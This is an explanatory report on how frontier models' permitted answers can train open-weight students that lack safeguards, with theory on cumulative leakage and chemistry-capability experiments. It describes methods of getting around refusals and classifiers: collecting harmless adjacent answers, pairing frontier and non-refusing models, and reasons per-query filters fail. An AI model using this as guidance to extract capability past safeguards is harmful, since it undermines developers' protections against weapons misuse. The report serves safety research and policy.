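# Frontier AI Models as Sources of Training Data for Models Without Safeguards

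## How one model's answers become another model's training data

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do it routinely, mostly with their own models, because a small student can learn much of what a large teacher can do and costs far less to run. Distillation also worries developers because they train their best models to refuse dangerous requests, and a student can learn from the permitted answers without learning to refuse.

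A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and people usually reach it only through its developer's service, where the developer can filter the traffic. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who wants help with, say, a chemical weapon needs a model that is both willing to answer and capable of answering correctly. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied how a model might come to have both properties in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, and a table in the slides by Kaunismaa and colleagues compares models on the two. Open-weight models are willing but weak on capability. Safeguarded frontier models are capable, but a user has to get past their safeguards first. An open-weight model trained on a frontier model's outputs could be both willing and capable. Such a model is an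 uncensored successor, meaning that it was trained partly on a frontier model's outputs and answers requests that the frontier model refuses.

Many open-weight models are released with refusals of their own, but their willingness counts as "high" because anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away.

Open-weight models are now close behind closed models in capability. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to 3 December 2026. The lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It also varies by skill. *Open-weight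 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a measurement by the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, one of the fields where misuse matters most.

### What refusals and classifiers decide

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the two phases of model training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across enormous datasets, including much of the public internet. It learns a great deal about chemistry, programming and other subjects this way, but it doesn't develop a consistent habit of answering or declining questions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

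Refusal training belongs to this second phase. The developer collects requests it considers harmful and trains the model to refuse them, or compares pairs of replies and trains the model towards the better one. The developer also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that the model still answers, for example, a pharmacist's questions about poisons. This training changes how the model replies to certain requests but leaves most of what it learned in pre-training intact.

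A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. *HaloGuard*, an open-weight classifier, returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the policy category that fits best. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the service then decides whether to allow the prompt, block it, route it elsewhere or send it for review. Anthropic chose routing when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a weaker Claude model answers the requests that the classifiers flag. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described how they screen live traffic. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower, more expensive model should assess.

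Anthropic builds a classifier by writing rules about what is allowed, generating examples from those rules, and training on the examples. Separating legitimate requests from dangerous ones is hard because they can look much the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could make similar requests. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked and sent to a weaker model, accepting many false positives. Two months later it narrowed what it blocked, so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did. When a provider reopens a subject for students and doctors, everyone else gets access too,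 including anyone collecting answers to train another model.

Anthropic's classifiers now read more text at once. The first generation judged inputs and outputs separately, and attackers exploited that separation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads the output together with its input, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on the same system, refers to the full conversational context. A first stage that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. In a month of use on one Claude model, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, so it rarely blocks ordinary users.

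Refusal training and classifiers of this sort are per-query safeguards. They judge a single request or conversation without considering the thousands of other requests the same person may have sent that week, or how the answers will be used. This design is sensible for the threat developers had in mind, a person who asks for dangerous help and then acts on it, because the harm comes from a single answer. Anthropic has taken a step towards campaign-level detection, the search for coordinated data collection across many queries and accounts. Fable 5 has a classifier for requests that look like part of a distillation attempt, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from models of that class, in part to find attacks that operate across many requests.

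### An ordinary synthetic-data pipeline

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote instead of people. Suppose a company wants a small model that summarises contracts well.

1. It writes prompts. People usually draft a modest number by hand, and a model multiplies them into variations.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each answer beside its prompt.
3. It filters the pairs. Software removes duplicates and broken answers, and where a result can be checked, as with computer code that either runs or fails, wrong ones too.
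4. It fine-tunes the student on the pairs that remain.
5. It tests the student on tasks held back from training, against the student's earlier score and usually against the teacher's.

In the fourth step the student goes through each stored answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student's parameters so as to reduce

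−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. The sum gets smaller as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. No term in it concerns safety. If the stored pairs include refusals, the student becomes more likely to refuse in similar cases. If the collector never sent a request that the teacher would decline, the pairs contain no refusals to imitate, however carefully the teacher's developer trained them in.

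In 2022 and 2023, the method worked roughly as follows, with models that are now obsolete. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) started from 175 handwritten tasks and had GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, generate similar instructions and answers to them. Filtering left 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs to be correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples still raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, scored by how far the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained using paid human annotators and private user data, scored 40.8.

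GPT-3 was both teacher and student in that experiment, so the knowledge cannot have come from a stronger model. Fine-tuning on flawed examples got GPT-3 to use knowledge it already had. This complicates later claims about distillation, because a student that improves after training on a teacher's answers may have learned something new or may only have become better at using what it learned in pre-training.

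Three months later, Stanford's *Alpaca* used a stronger model as the teacher. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) collected 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500 and fine-tuned a small Meta model on them for less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. The test covered everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, and the group warned that it was limited in scale and diversity. The result is not evidence that Alpaca would match its teacher in chemistry. The low price drew attention, and the terms of Alpaca's release perhaps deserve it too. OpenAI prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, so the group restricted Alpaca to academic research. The group also wrote that it had not designed adequate safety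 measures, and it later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

Distillation is now standard practice at the large developers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the main site for sharing open-weight models, reviews recent technical reports and finds it nearly everywhere. Google's Gemma 3 learned from a larger teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained small models on the written reasoning of its large R1. In a newer use, a developer trains separate versions of a model for mathematics, code and other fields, then distils them all into one student. NVIDIA did this with more than ten teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. For the Qwen3 models, distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) and gave better results. Companies also distil to make models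 small enough for a phone or specialised for a single trade, and OpenAI sells its customers tools for this. Anthropic uses a similar method for safeguards, training its classifiers on synthetic data.

Developers who distil their own models have an advantage over outsiders because they can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Outsiders generally get only the text, but text can be enough to train a student. DeepSeek trained its small distilled R1 models on text alone.

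### Other ways in: reasoning, cleaning and grading

Besides question-and-answer pairs, CNAS lists three other forms in which a teacher's output enters training. The first is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Traces make good training material because the student can imitate the steps as well as the result, and many providers hide them for this reason. The second is data cleaning, in which the teacher picks out duplicates, errors and low-quality text in material from elsewhere, so its judgement shapes the training set even if none of its own sentences end up there. The third is grading, in which the teacher marks the student's attempts at problems and the marks serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Access to a frontier model is most useful for grading hard tasks, because nearly any model can check a sum but only a very capable one can mark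 the conversion of a whole codebase into another programming language.

The February 2026 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, adds critiquing to the list. In critiquing, the student's developer submits a piece of reasoning and asks the teacher to improve it. The brief notes that all of these methods also have benign uses. A software company that has a frontier model grade its programmers' code sends much the same requests as a competitor that is building a reward signal. In cleaning and grading, the teacher may return only a label or a number, which gives a classifier that looks for dangerous content very little to detect.

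Distillation is called adversarial when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules, usually through disguised accounts. The Forum uses the term in a similar way, while CNAS reserves it for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary. Under either definition, the term describes how someone got the answers, not how the student will behave. A company that breaks a provider's terms can still train its student to refuse harmful requests, and a hobbyist can use permissively licensed data to build a model that refuses nothing.

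### Four routes to an uncensored successor

The crudest method is to ask the teacher model for dangerous questions and answers, then train a student on both. Refusal training is designed to block these requests, because each is one that an attacker might send to use the answer directly. The model declines them for the same reason whether the person asking means to read the answer or train on it. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmful data is better than harmless data for training a model on harmful tasks, so a collector who cannot get it has to use less effective material.

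The collector can settle for harmless answers from related fields. Dangerous work in any science depends on a large body of ordinary knowledge, which a frontier model will explain to any student who asks. No single answer of this kind warrants a refusal, and a model that refused them all would be useless for teaching or industry. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training on such answers closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a frontier model without working safeguards. Refusal training was not meant to prevent this, and making it strict enough to stop the collector would also mean refusing a great many chemists.

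A developer with no interest in dangerous subjects can also produce an uncensored successor. It copies general capabilities, such as coding or mathematical reasoning, to build a competitive product, then releases the student with weaker safeguards than the teacher had. The Frontier Model Forum's main worry is that capabilities transfer without the safety measures. Its brief argues that such a student keeps strong coding skills but learns little, if any, of its source's safety training, which fits the arithmetic of imitation given above. The brief reports no measurements, and the Forum speaks for companies that sell access to the teachers. Anthropic gives the same reason for Fable 5's distillation classifier, saying that near-frontier capabilities could spread and reach the public without appropriate safeguards. The teacher's refusals don't prevent this kind of copying, because the collector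 doesn't need to ask anything the teacher would refuse. Whether the student refuses depends on what its developer does after the copying and, if the student is open-weight, on how anyone else later modifies it.

The remaining route doesn't use a frontier model directly. Someone takes an open-weight model that already answers everything and uses it as the teacher. It will write the harmful examples that a frontier model declines to write, on a private computer where no provider sees the traffic. The teacher's own ability limits this route. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared a frontier teacher's answers with training data that the open-weight model generated itself, and only the frontier teacher's answers brought consistent improvement across all four models and both measures of quality that they tried. In that comparison, though, the open-weight teacher was no more capable than its student,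 and an uncensored teacher can be much larger than the model it trains. The teacher may also have gained some of its abilities from a frontier model. CNAS observes that once one developer has absorbed a frontier model's abilities, others can freely distil from the result. The frontier provider's refusals, classifiers and account checks can't restrict this later distillation, and each stronger open-weight release raises the limit on what students can learn from it.

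## Theory: why answers that are each safe can form an unsafe dataset

Suppose a collector sends n prompts x₁, …, xₙ to a frontier model and stores the answers a₁, …, aₙ. A per-query safeguard gives each prompt and its answer a harm score h, and lets the answer through only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. Every pair in the collector's dataset D therefore satisfies

h(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ τ.

The developer also wants a model trained on the whole set to gain little dangerous capability. Write W for the student before training, T(W, D) for the same student after training on D, and C for a model's score on dangerous tasks. The developer then wants

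C(T(W, D)) − C(W) ≤ γ

for some small γ. The first condition doesn't imply the second, because h depends on one pair at a time, while the gain depends on all the pairs together and on what the student could already do. Small gains can add up. Answers that reveal nothing separately can also reveal a good deal in combination.

An artificial example shows how two answers can combine to reveal a secret. Let s be a secret digit and r another digit, drawn at random. One answer gives r, and the other gives the last digit of r + s. Whatever s is, each answer is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so neither alone reveals anything about s. A reader with both can recover s exactly by subtracting r from the second answer and adding 10 if the result is negative. A perfect judge of single answers would correctly score each at zero for what it reveals about s.

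Two recent papers prove that AI agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal case with three capabilities, where reaching the forbidden one requires both of the others. Two agents that each have one of the required capabilities can't reach it alone, but can together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs agents that are safe with some partners and unsafe with others, so approving agents individually can't guarantee that a pair is safe. These counterexamples disprove a general guarantee, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Training data can behave similarly. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that the same examples may have little effect in one dataset and a large effect in another, although they studied traits such as answering in German,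 not dangerous capability.

### What a filter can decide about one text

Even a single text can be hard to judge. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined what a filter that sorts texts by meaning can achieve. For computer programs, they relied on Rice's theorem from computability theory, which shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class contains every possible behaviour or none. So no filter can correctly sort every program a model might write. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, as the group concedes, but virus detection has remained hard on real computers.

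Their second result also covers texts of limited length. A text can contain a hidden message that a reader with the right key can decode. If the model can apply any reversible encoding and the provider doesn't know which keys a reader holds, any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that treats encoded and unencoded versions alike must therefore permit everything or nothing. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) later showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering either prompts or outputs also faces severe computational barriers.

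These are worst-case results, and a filter that fails on contrived inputs may still work on nearly all real traffic. They also matter less for distillation than they first appear to. Someone collecting ordinary chemistry answers, for example, doesn't need to disguise them, because they contain no hidden meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 argument about composition is closer to the problem. They describe a forbidden text w as permissible parts e₁, …, eₙ put together according to a structure S. If a user requests the parts in separate conversations, the filter checks each one without access to the other parts or S. A better filter doesn't help, because it can classify every part correctly and still let the whole set through.

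However, the user has to know S. A model that will output any letter of the alphabet hasn't revealed any secrets, because only someone who already knew the text could put the letters in order. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their argument can require strong assumptions about the user, and that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case. Presumably, many people who could assemble the parts of something dangerous need little help with the parts themselves.

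Training may relax this condition, because the student model can do some of the assembling. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a language model trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could afterwards state whether the coin was biased, though no single flip shows a bias. Another model, trained only on pairs of the form (x, f(x)), could define the function f. The tasks were small and artificial, and inferring that a coin is biased is much simpler than inferring a working chemical procedure. Still, the collector didn't have to know the conclusion beforehand, and the composition argument had looked weak on the assumption that the collector did.

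Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) show a similar limit for services that check customers' fine-tuning data item by item, in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. Glukhov and colleagues had already concluded from their own results that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a classifier good enough to solve it.

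### Measuring what safe answers leak

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to count the harm that permitted answers do together. Tests of safeguards usually ask whether an attacker made the model output something forbidden. The group asked how much more confident the attacker became in a forbidden conclusion, whatever the model had written. If p is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

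p′ log(p′ / p).

The factor p′ in front gives more weight to an increase in confidence when the adversary ends up more confident. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and going from 0.001 to 0.009 both make an adversary nine times as confident. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, where the adversary is still almost certainly wrong.

A safeguard meets the group's standard at level ε if the expected leakage from one answer never exceeds ε, even for the best-placed adversary asking the most revealing question. For n answers they prove that

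total leakage ≤ nε + (a term for dependence between the answers).

The two parts correspond to two ways a safe-looking set can be unsafe. The first, nε, adds up the leaks from individual answers. The second, the dependence term, covers cases like the secret digit, where each answer alone leaks nothing, so nε is zero, but the pair reveals the digit. This term is zero if the answers are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. The theorem covers safeguards that ignore a user's history, which is realistic when anyone can open a fresh conversation.

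To see how much such a guarantee would reduce a model's usefulness, the group analysed a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. Here t is ε divided by the largest amount that any single answer could leak, capped at 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst answer leaks 0.5 and the developer will tolerate a total leak of 1 over 5,000 answers, ignoring dependence between them. Each answer may then leak 0.0002, so t is 0.0004 and the service would answer one question in 2,500. Its usefulness to honest customers falls by the same factor, and doubling the number of answers to guard against halves it again.

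A better mechanism could give honest users more information, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every mechanism meeting their standard. An honest user can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what an adversary wants to know, or if the answer pushes an adversary towards harmless conclusions. The limit doesn't affect a historian of opera, but a chemist whose questions overlap with those of a weapons maker loses a great deal of information, which no filter can restore without also raising ε.

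This trade-off applies to safeguards with provable guarantees, and many of the defences developers rely on have none. A safeguard may fall far short of the standard and still stop most people who would misuse a model. The result rules out a safeguard that provably bounds the total leak while leaving dual-use subjects fully open.

### An illustration of how small risks accumulate

Glukhov and colleagues took their approach from privacy research, where people had already made the same mistake. Organisations used to publish datasets with the names removed, and others identified individuals from combinations of the remaining attributes. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical response, limits how much any one person's data can change the results and tracks how those limits add up over many releases.

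To illustrate how the same accounting could apply to safeguards, suppose each permitted answer can multiply an adversary's chance of success by at most e^0.001. One answer can then raise that chance by about 0.1%, which a developer would probably accept. But 5,000 answers can multiply it by up to (e^0.001)^5000 = e^5, or about 148. An adversary who began with a 0.01% chance of success could end with about 1.5%. The 0.001 is invented, and nobody has measured such a figure for a real model's answers.

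The factor of 148 is a ceiling. It assumes that every answer helps as much as its limit permits, that all of them help towards the same goal, and that none repeats another. It can also be too high to mean anything. For an adversary who starts at 1%, multiplying by 148 gives a probability above 1, so the bound excludes nothing. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that simple addition of this kind can't be improved for every mechanism if the guarantee has to hold without further exceptions. Allowing a small probability δ of an exception makes the limit much lower. The formula in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the sum nε with

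√(2n ln(1/δ)) · ε + nε(e^ε − 1).

With ε at 0.001 and an exception of one in a million, the two methods give these limits:

| Number of answers | Largest factor, simple addition | Largest factor, with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 1.18 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 1.46 |

The gap is very large at 5,000 answers. Privacy mechanisms add random noise, so some releases point towards the truth and others away from it, and much of the effect cancels out. A frontier model's answers have neither this noise nor a privacy guarantee, so 1.46 doesn't predict the effect of distillation either. The real factor could be close to 1 if most answers are irrelevant.

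To keep the total factor below 2 by simple addition, a developer would have to limit each answer to about 0.00014 if the collector wants 5,000 answers, and to about 0.0000007 if the collector wants a million. The right limit depends on n, the number of answers collected, which a per-query safeguard has no access to. A limit loose enough for a student with five questions is far too loose for a collector with a million, which is one reason for interest in detectors that track activity across queries.

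### Combinations of safe models

The same problem arises with whole models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an adversary with access to a set of models. At each turn the adversary picks a model and a prompt based on everything so far, and succeeds if some output meets a condition, such as being a working malicious program. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary test that developers run before a release. With two models, the adversary can give the hard but harmless part of a task to a frontier model and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that doesn't refuse.

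In one experiment, models were asked to write code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model of the time, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded together in 43% of cases. Neither exceeded about 3% alone, even when it worked in steps, so splitting up the task can't explain the increase. Working with Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate of the open-weight Mistral 7B from 24% to 50%, but that of the larger Mixtral only from 25% to 31%.

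These models are now obsolete, GPT-4 graded the outputs instead of security experts, and Claude wrote the programming questions. Jones and colleagues also didn't try very hard to defeat the frontier models' safeguards directly, and they suspect that doing so would have worked better on some tasks. But grading errors probably can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, and the frontier model never had to produce anything malicious.

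The adversary that Jones and colleagues describe combines the models at the time of use, so every new task requires new answers from the frontier model, and the provider can stop this by closing the account. Distillation combines the models during training instead. Once the collector has the answers, the student model no longer needs the frontier model, and the provider has no further traffic to monitor. Jones and colleagues mentioned that future adversaries might fine-tune an open-weight model this way, and Kaunismaa and colleagues later tested it.

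In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is the phishing email, which contains an urgent deadline and a link to click. Legitimate emails can contain both too. The harm is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write legitimate ones too.

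Their argument applies even more strongly to distillation. A model that answers a chemistry question has no information about the collector's purpose, as in the email case, or about the other 5,000 answers. But some of their remedies suit distillation poorly. They want defences placed where the harm occurs, such as scanners that catch phishing emails regardless of how they were written. For weapons, laboratories and suppliers of materials provide some equivalent, but they have less room for error than a spam filter.

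Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, and they don't consider refusal training useless. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to their blanket wording. He argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that the task is to decide which belong where. The evidence on distillation so far favours O'Keefe's view, because the teacher's refusals leave the collector with less effective training data.

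### Three replies

The objection that most answers add nothing new is partly right. The total leak is the sum of what each answer adds to the answers before it, and it can't exceed what the adversary didn't know to begin with. Once someone has worked out the secret digit, a third answer about it adds nothing. Real datasets contain a lot of repetition, so leakage should level off well below nε. How soon it does so depends on the subject and on what the collector asks, and a collector has every reason to avoid paying for the same answer twice.

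Another reply is that textbooks contain the same facts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. They conclude that people should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the resources an attacker already has. That is the right comparison, so C(T(W, D)) − C(W) should be measured alongside the same difference for a student trained on public material. Kaunismaa and colleagues made this comparison and found that a frontier model's answers improved their student models, while open chemistry textbooks helped little or made them worse. Access to these textbooks was therefore no substitute for access to the teacher. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, and the students trained on them as continuous text instead of as questions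 and answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effects of detail and format.

The remaining reply, that a bound on information doesn't measure skill, helps explain that result, which would be puzzling if training only transferred facts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Claude Shannon's theory of information, the basis of most such bounds, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A worked solution gives that reader nothing beyond the axioms and rules it follows from, but a real learner can gain a great deal from it. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure, because the rules of its board games fit on a page, but reached a superhuman level of play using those rules and its own practice games.

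Finzi and colleagues propose a different quantity, epiplexity, for how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the learner's error curve during training and the curve's final level. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. A high value for a set of chemistry answers therefore wouldn't show that the student had become dangerous.

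The point about skill can be reassuring, which is usually why people raise it, but it also weakens the protection that a leakage bound would offer. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage by how confident an adversary became of the right option in a multiple-choice test, and an adversary with that confidence may still be unable to carry out the procedure. However, the proofs in the 2024 paper assume that the adversary's beliefs follow the laws of probability exactly, so further processing can't draw more from the answers than they contained at the start. Student models in training don't work like that, as GPT-3's gains from its own examples showed. A developer could meet a strict limit on leaked information and still find that a student model had become much better at using what it already knew.

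So even with a safeguard far stronger than any now in use, the developer could not prove from theory alone that its second condition holds. Nobody has measured ε for an ordinary answer or knows how much thousands of real answers overlap or reinforce one another, and there is no known formula for converting leaked information into competence at a task. Researchers can avoid these unknowns by training a student on permitted answers and measuring C before and after.

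## Experiments on how much capability passes through permitted answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much chemistry capability passes through permitted answers and presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's harmless answers in a related field, then tested the trained models on eight hazardous chemistry tasks. The open-weight models already answered everything before this training, so higher scores afterwards meant better answers, not greater willingness to answer.

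### Performance gap recovered

A raw score on a hazardous task is hard to interpret without knowing what a weak model and a strong model would get. The group therefore reported the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the two that training closes. W is again the student before training, T(W, D) the student after it and C the score, while S is a strong model with no working safeguards:

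PGR = [C(T(W, D)) − C(W)] / [C(S) − C(W)].

For example, if the student scores 2.0 before training and 3.0 after it, and the strong model scores 4.5, training has closed 1.0 of the 2.5-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR is negative if the student gets worse and above 100% if it outscores the strong model. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated the PGR for each task and averaged the results.

The percentage can mislead when students start at different scores. Suppose a smaller student starts at 1.0 and recovers 25% of its 3.5-point gap to the same strong model. It gains about 0.9 points, nearly as much as the larger student, but still finishes well below the larger student. The percentage also depends on the choice of strong model. If the larger student had reached 4.0, it would have recovered 80% of the gap to a model that scores 4.5, but only 40% of the gap to one that scores 7.0.

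### Gains on the chemistry tasks

The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model of 2024. The strong model in the formula was the same model without working safeguards. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight student with 70 billion parameters, recovered 38.8% of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%, the smallest gain of the four students.

Textbooks and the students' own answers were poor substitutes for the teacher's answers. GPT-3 did improve by training on its own output in *Self-Instruct*, but it was bad at following instructions, so it could improve easily. The models of 2024 already followed instructions well, which is probably why training on their own output helped them so little.

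A better teacher, on the other hand, made a large difference. The same 70B student recovered 71.1% of the gap when the group trained it on answers from Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025. Each newer teacher from Anthropic or OpenAI produced a larger gain than its predecessor from the same company. The gap is measured against the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the student had come most of the way to a frontier model less than a year old, though Claude 4 Opus was presumably further ahead.

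Results also varied widely across tasks. On one task the student reached about 180%, well past Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that task is part of the 71.1% average, as it seems to be, it contributes 22.5 percentage points, and the other seven tasks average about 56%. The student was probably clearly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several of those seven.

Some tasks kept improving with more data, up to the largest dataset the group tried, while others levelled off early. The leakage theory did not predict how soon further answers would stop helping, and in this experiment that depended on the task.

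The group also varied how closely the harmless answers related to the hazardous tasks. The closest material gave a PGR of 33.7% in this comparison, and more distant fields gave 7% to 17%, with standard errors of about three to four points. The answers had much the same length and layout in every field, so the distant fields should have worked about as well if the students were only learning the teacher's style. Attributing the 7% to 17% to style and general tidiness would leave roughly 17 to 26 points for learning closer to the subject, though this split is imprecise because a distant science may also teach something relevant.

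Kaunismaa and colleagues call this drop somewhat promising for defenders. If only closely related answers transfer capability well, a provider might need to restrict only a small area of science. But that area includes ordinary professional work, and their test of a real filter suggests that its boundaries are hard to identify.

### What the safeguards prevented

To estimate how much a collector loses by having to settle for harmless answers, the group built a harmful dataset from the teacher without its safeguards and compared it with a harmless one. The 70B student recovered 50.9% of the gap with the harmful data and 33.7% with the harmless data. (The main experiment's 38.8% came from a different harmless dataset.) The loss is

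(50.9 − 33.7) / 50.9 ≈ 34%,

so the safeguards removed about a third of the gain.

This probably understates the protection. The group had removed anything that mentioned the substances in the eight tasks from the harmful dataset, so that the student couldn't memorise the test answers. Someone with free access to harmful answers would have no reason to leave those out, and wouldn't need a student model, because they could give the eight tasks to the teacher and get its full performance. Safeguards that let a determined collector close only a little over a third of the gap have prevented a good deal.

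But better teachers can cancel out this protection. The student reached 71.1% with harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, compared with 50.9% with harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if a provider blocks every harmful answer from its new model, that model could therefore help a collector more than the provider's older model would with no safeguards.

The group also tested a demonstration system behind Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. It refused 99.92% of one set of harmless questions, answering about one in 1,250. It refused even very basic chemistry questions. The group still obtained a dataset from this system, and the student trained on it recovered 49.0%. A student trained on harmless answers from a similar model without the classifiers recovered 47.2%, so the classifiers made no visible difference.

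The refusal rate on harmless questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a collector can learn. Kaunismaa and colleagues concluded that the classifiers offer essentially no protection in some areas, and that closing the gap would require blocking content that nobody considers dangerous. Providers have since done the opposite. Anthropic's newer classifiers rarely refuse harmless queries, which is much better for customers but presumably makes ordinary chemistry answers easier to collect.

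### How far to trust the grading

These percentages depend on how the answers were scored. Kaunismaa and colleagues used two methods. The simpler one counted how many expected technical keywords an answer contained. The second, which produced the figures above, had another frontier model compare each answer with reference answers, step by step, and score it from 0 to 8, where 4 meant it was as good as the references.

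Specialists in chemical weapons checked the two grading methods by judging 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks. The comparison method agreed with the specialists on 88% of pairs and the keyword count on 75%, barely more than the 72% that always choosing the longer answer would have achieved. The keyword count also gave larger results (61.5% for the 70B student instead of 38.8%), which deserve little weight. Both methods tend to favor longer answers, so the group kept answers to similar lengths for the main comparisons.

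An agreement rate of 88% is good, but some of the pairs were probably easy to judge. The answers came from the untrained student, the trained student and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so in many pairs one answer may have been plainly better. In a harder check, the group had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers. The comparison method lowered the score in only about half of the cases, and the keyword count in about a tenth.

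Missing half of the mistakes is serious in chemistry, where one wrong step can ruin a whole procedure. The effect on PGR is less clear. If the grader overlooks mistakes at the same rate in every model's answers, much of the error may cancel out, because PGR divides one difference in scores by another. But if training made the student's mistakes harder to spot, as might happen when a model picks up its teacher's fluency, the reported gains are too high.

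The upper mark is also lower than it sounds. As a further check, the group had the comparison method grade about 2,000 published laboratory procedures for harmless substances, all vetted by experts, alongside the models' own attempts at the same tasks. The published procedures averaged 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and the untrained Llama 0.8. A student that recovered 38.8% of the gap between the two models on that scale would score

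0.8 + 0.388 × (2.6 − 0.8) ≈ 1.5,

which is still far below the published procedures. Nobody ran the trained student on this set, so the 1.5 is only an illustration. It does show that even a PGR of 100% would mean matching a chatbot of 2024 and not a competent chemist.

Nobody carried out the hazardous procedures in a laboratory, and no novices tried to use the models' advice. The study therefore doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much better someone can do a harmful task with a given model than without it. A written plan may improve without making its reader more likely to succeed, particularly if the obstacles are materials and practical skill. The figures are better evidence of what the student models learned than of how dangerous they are.

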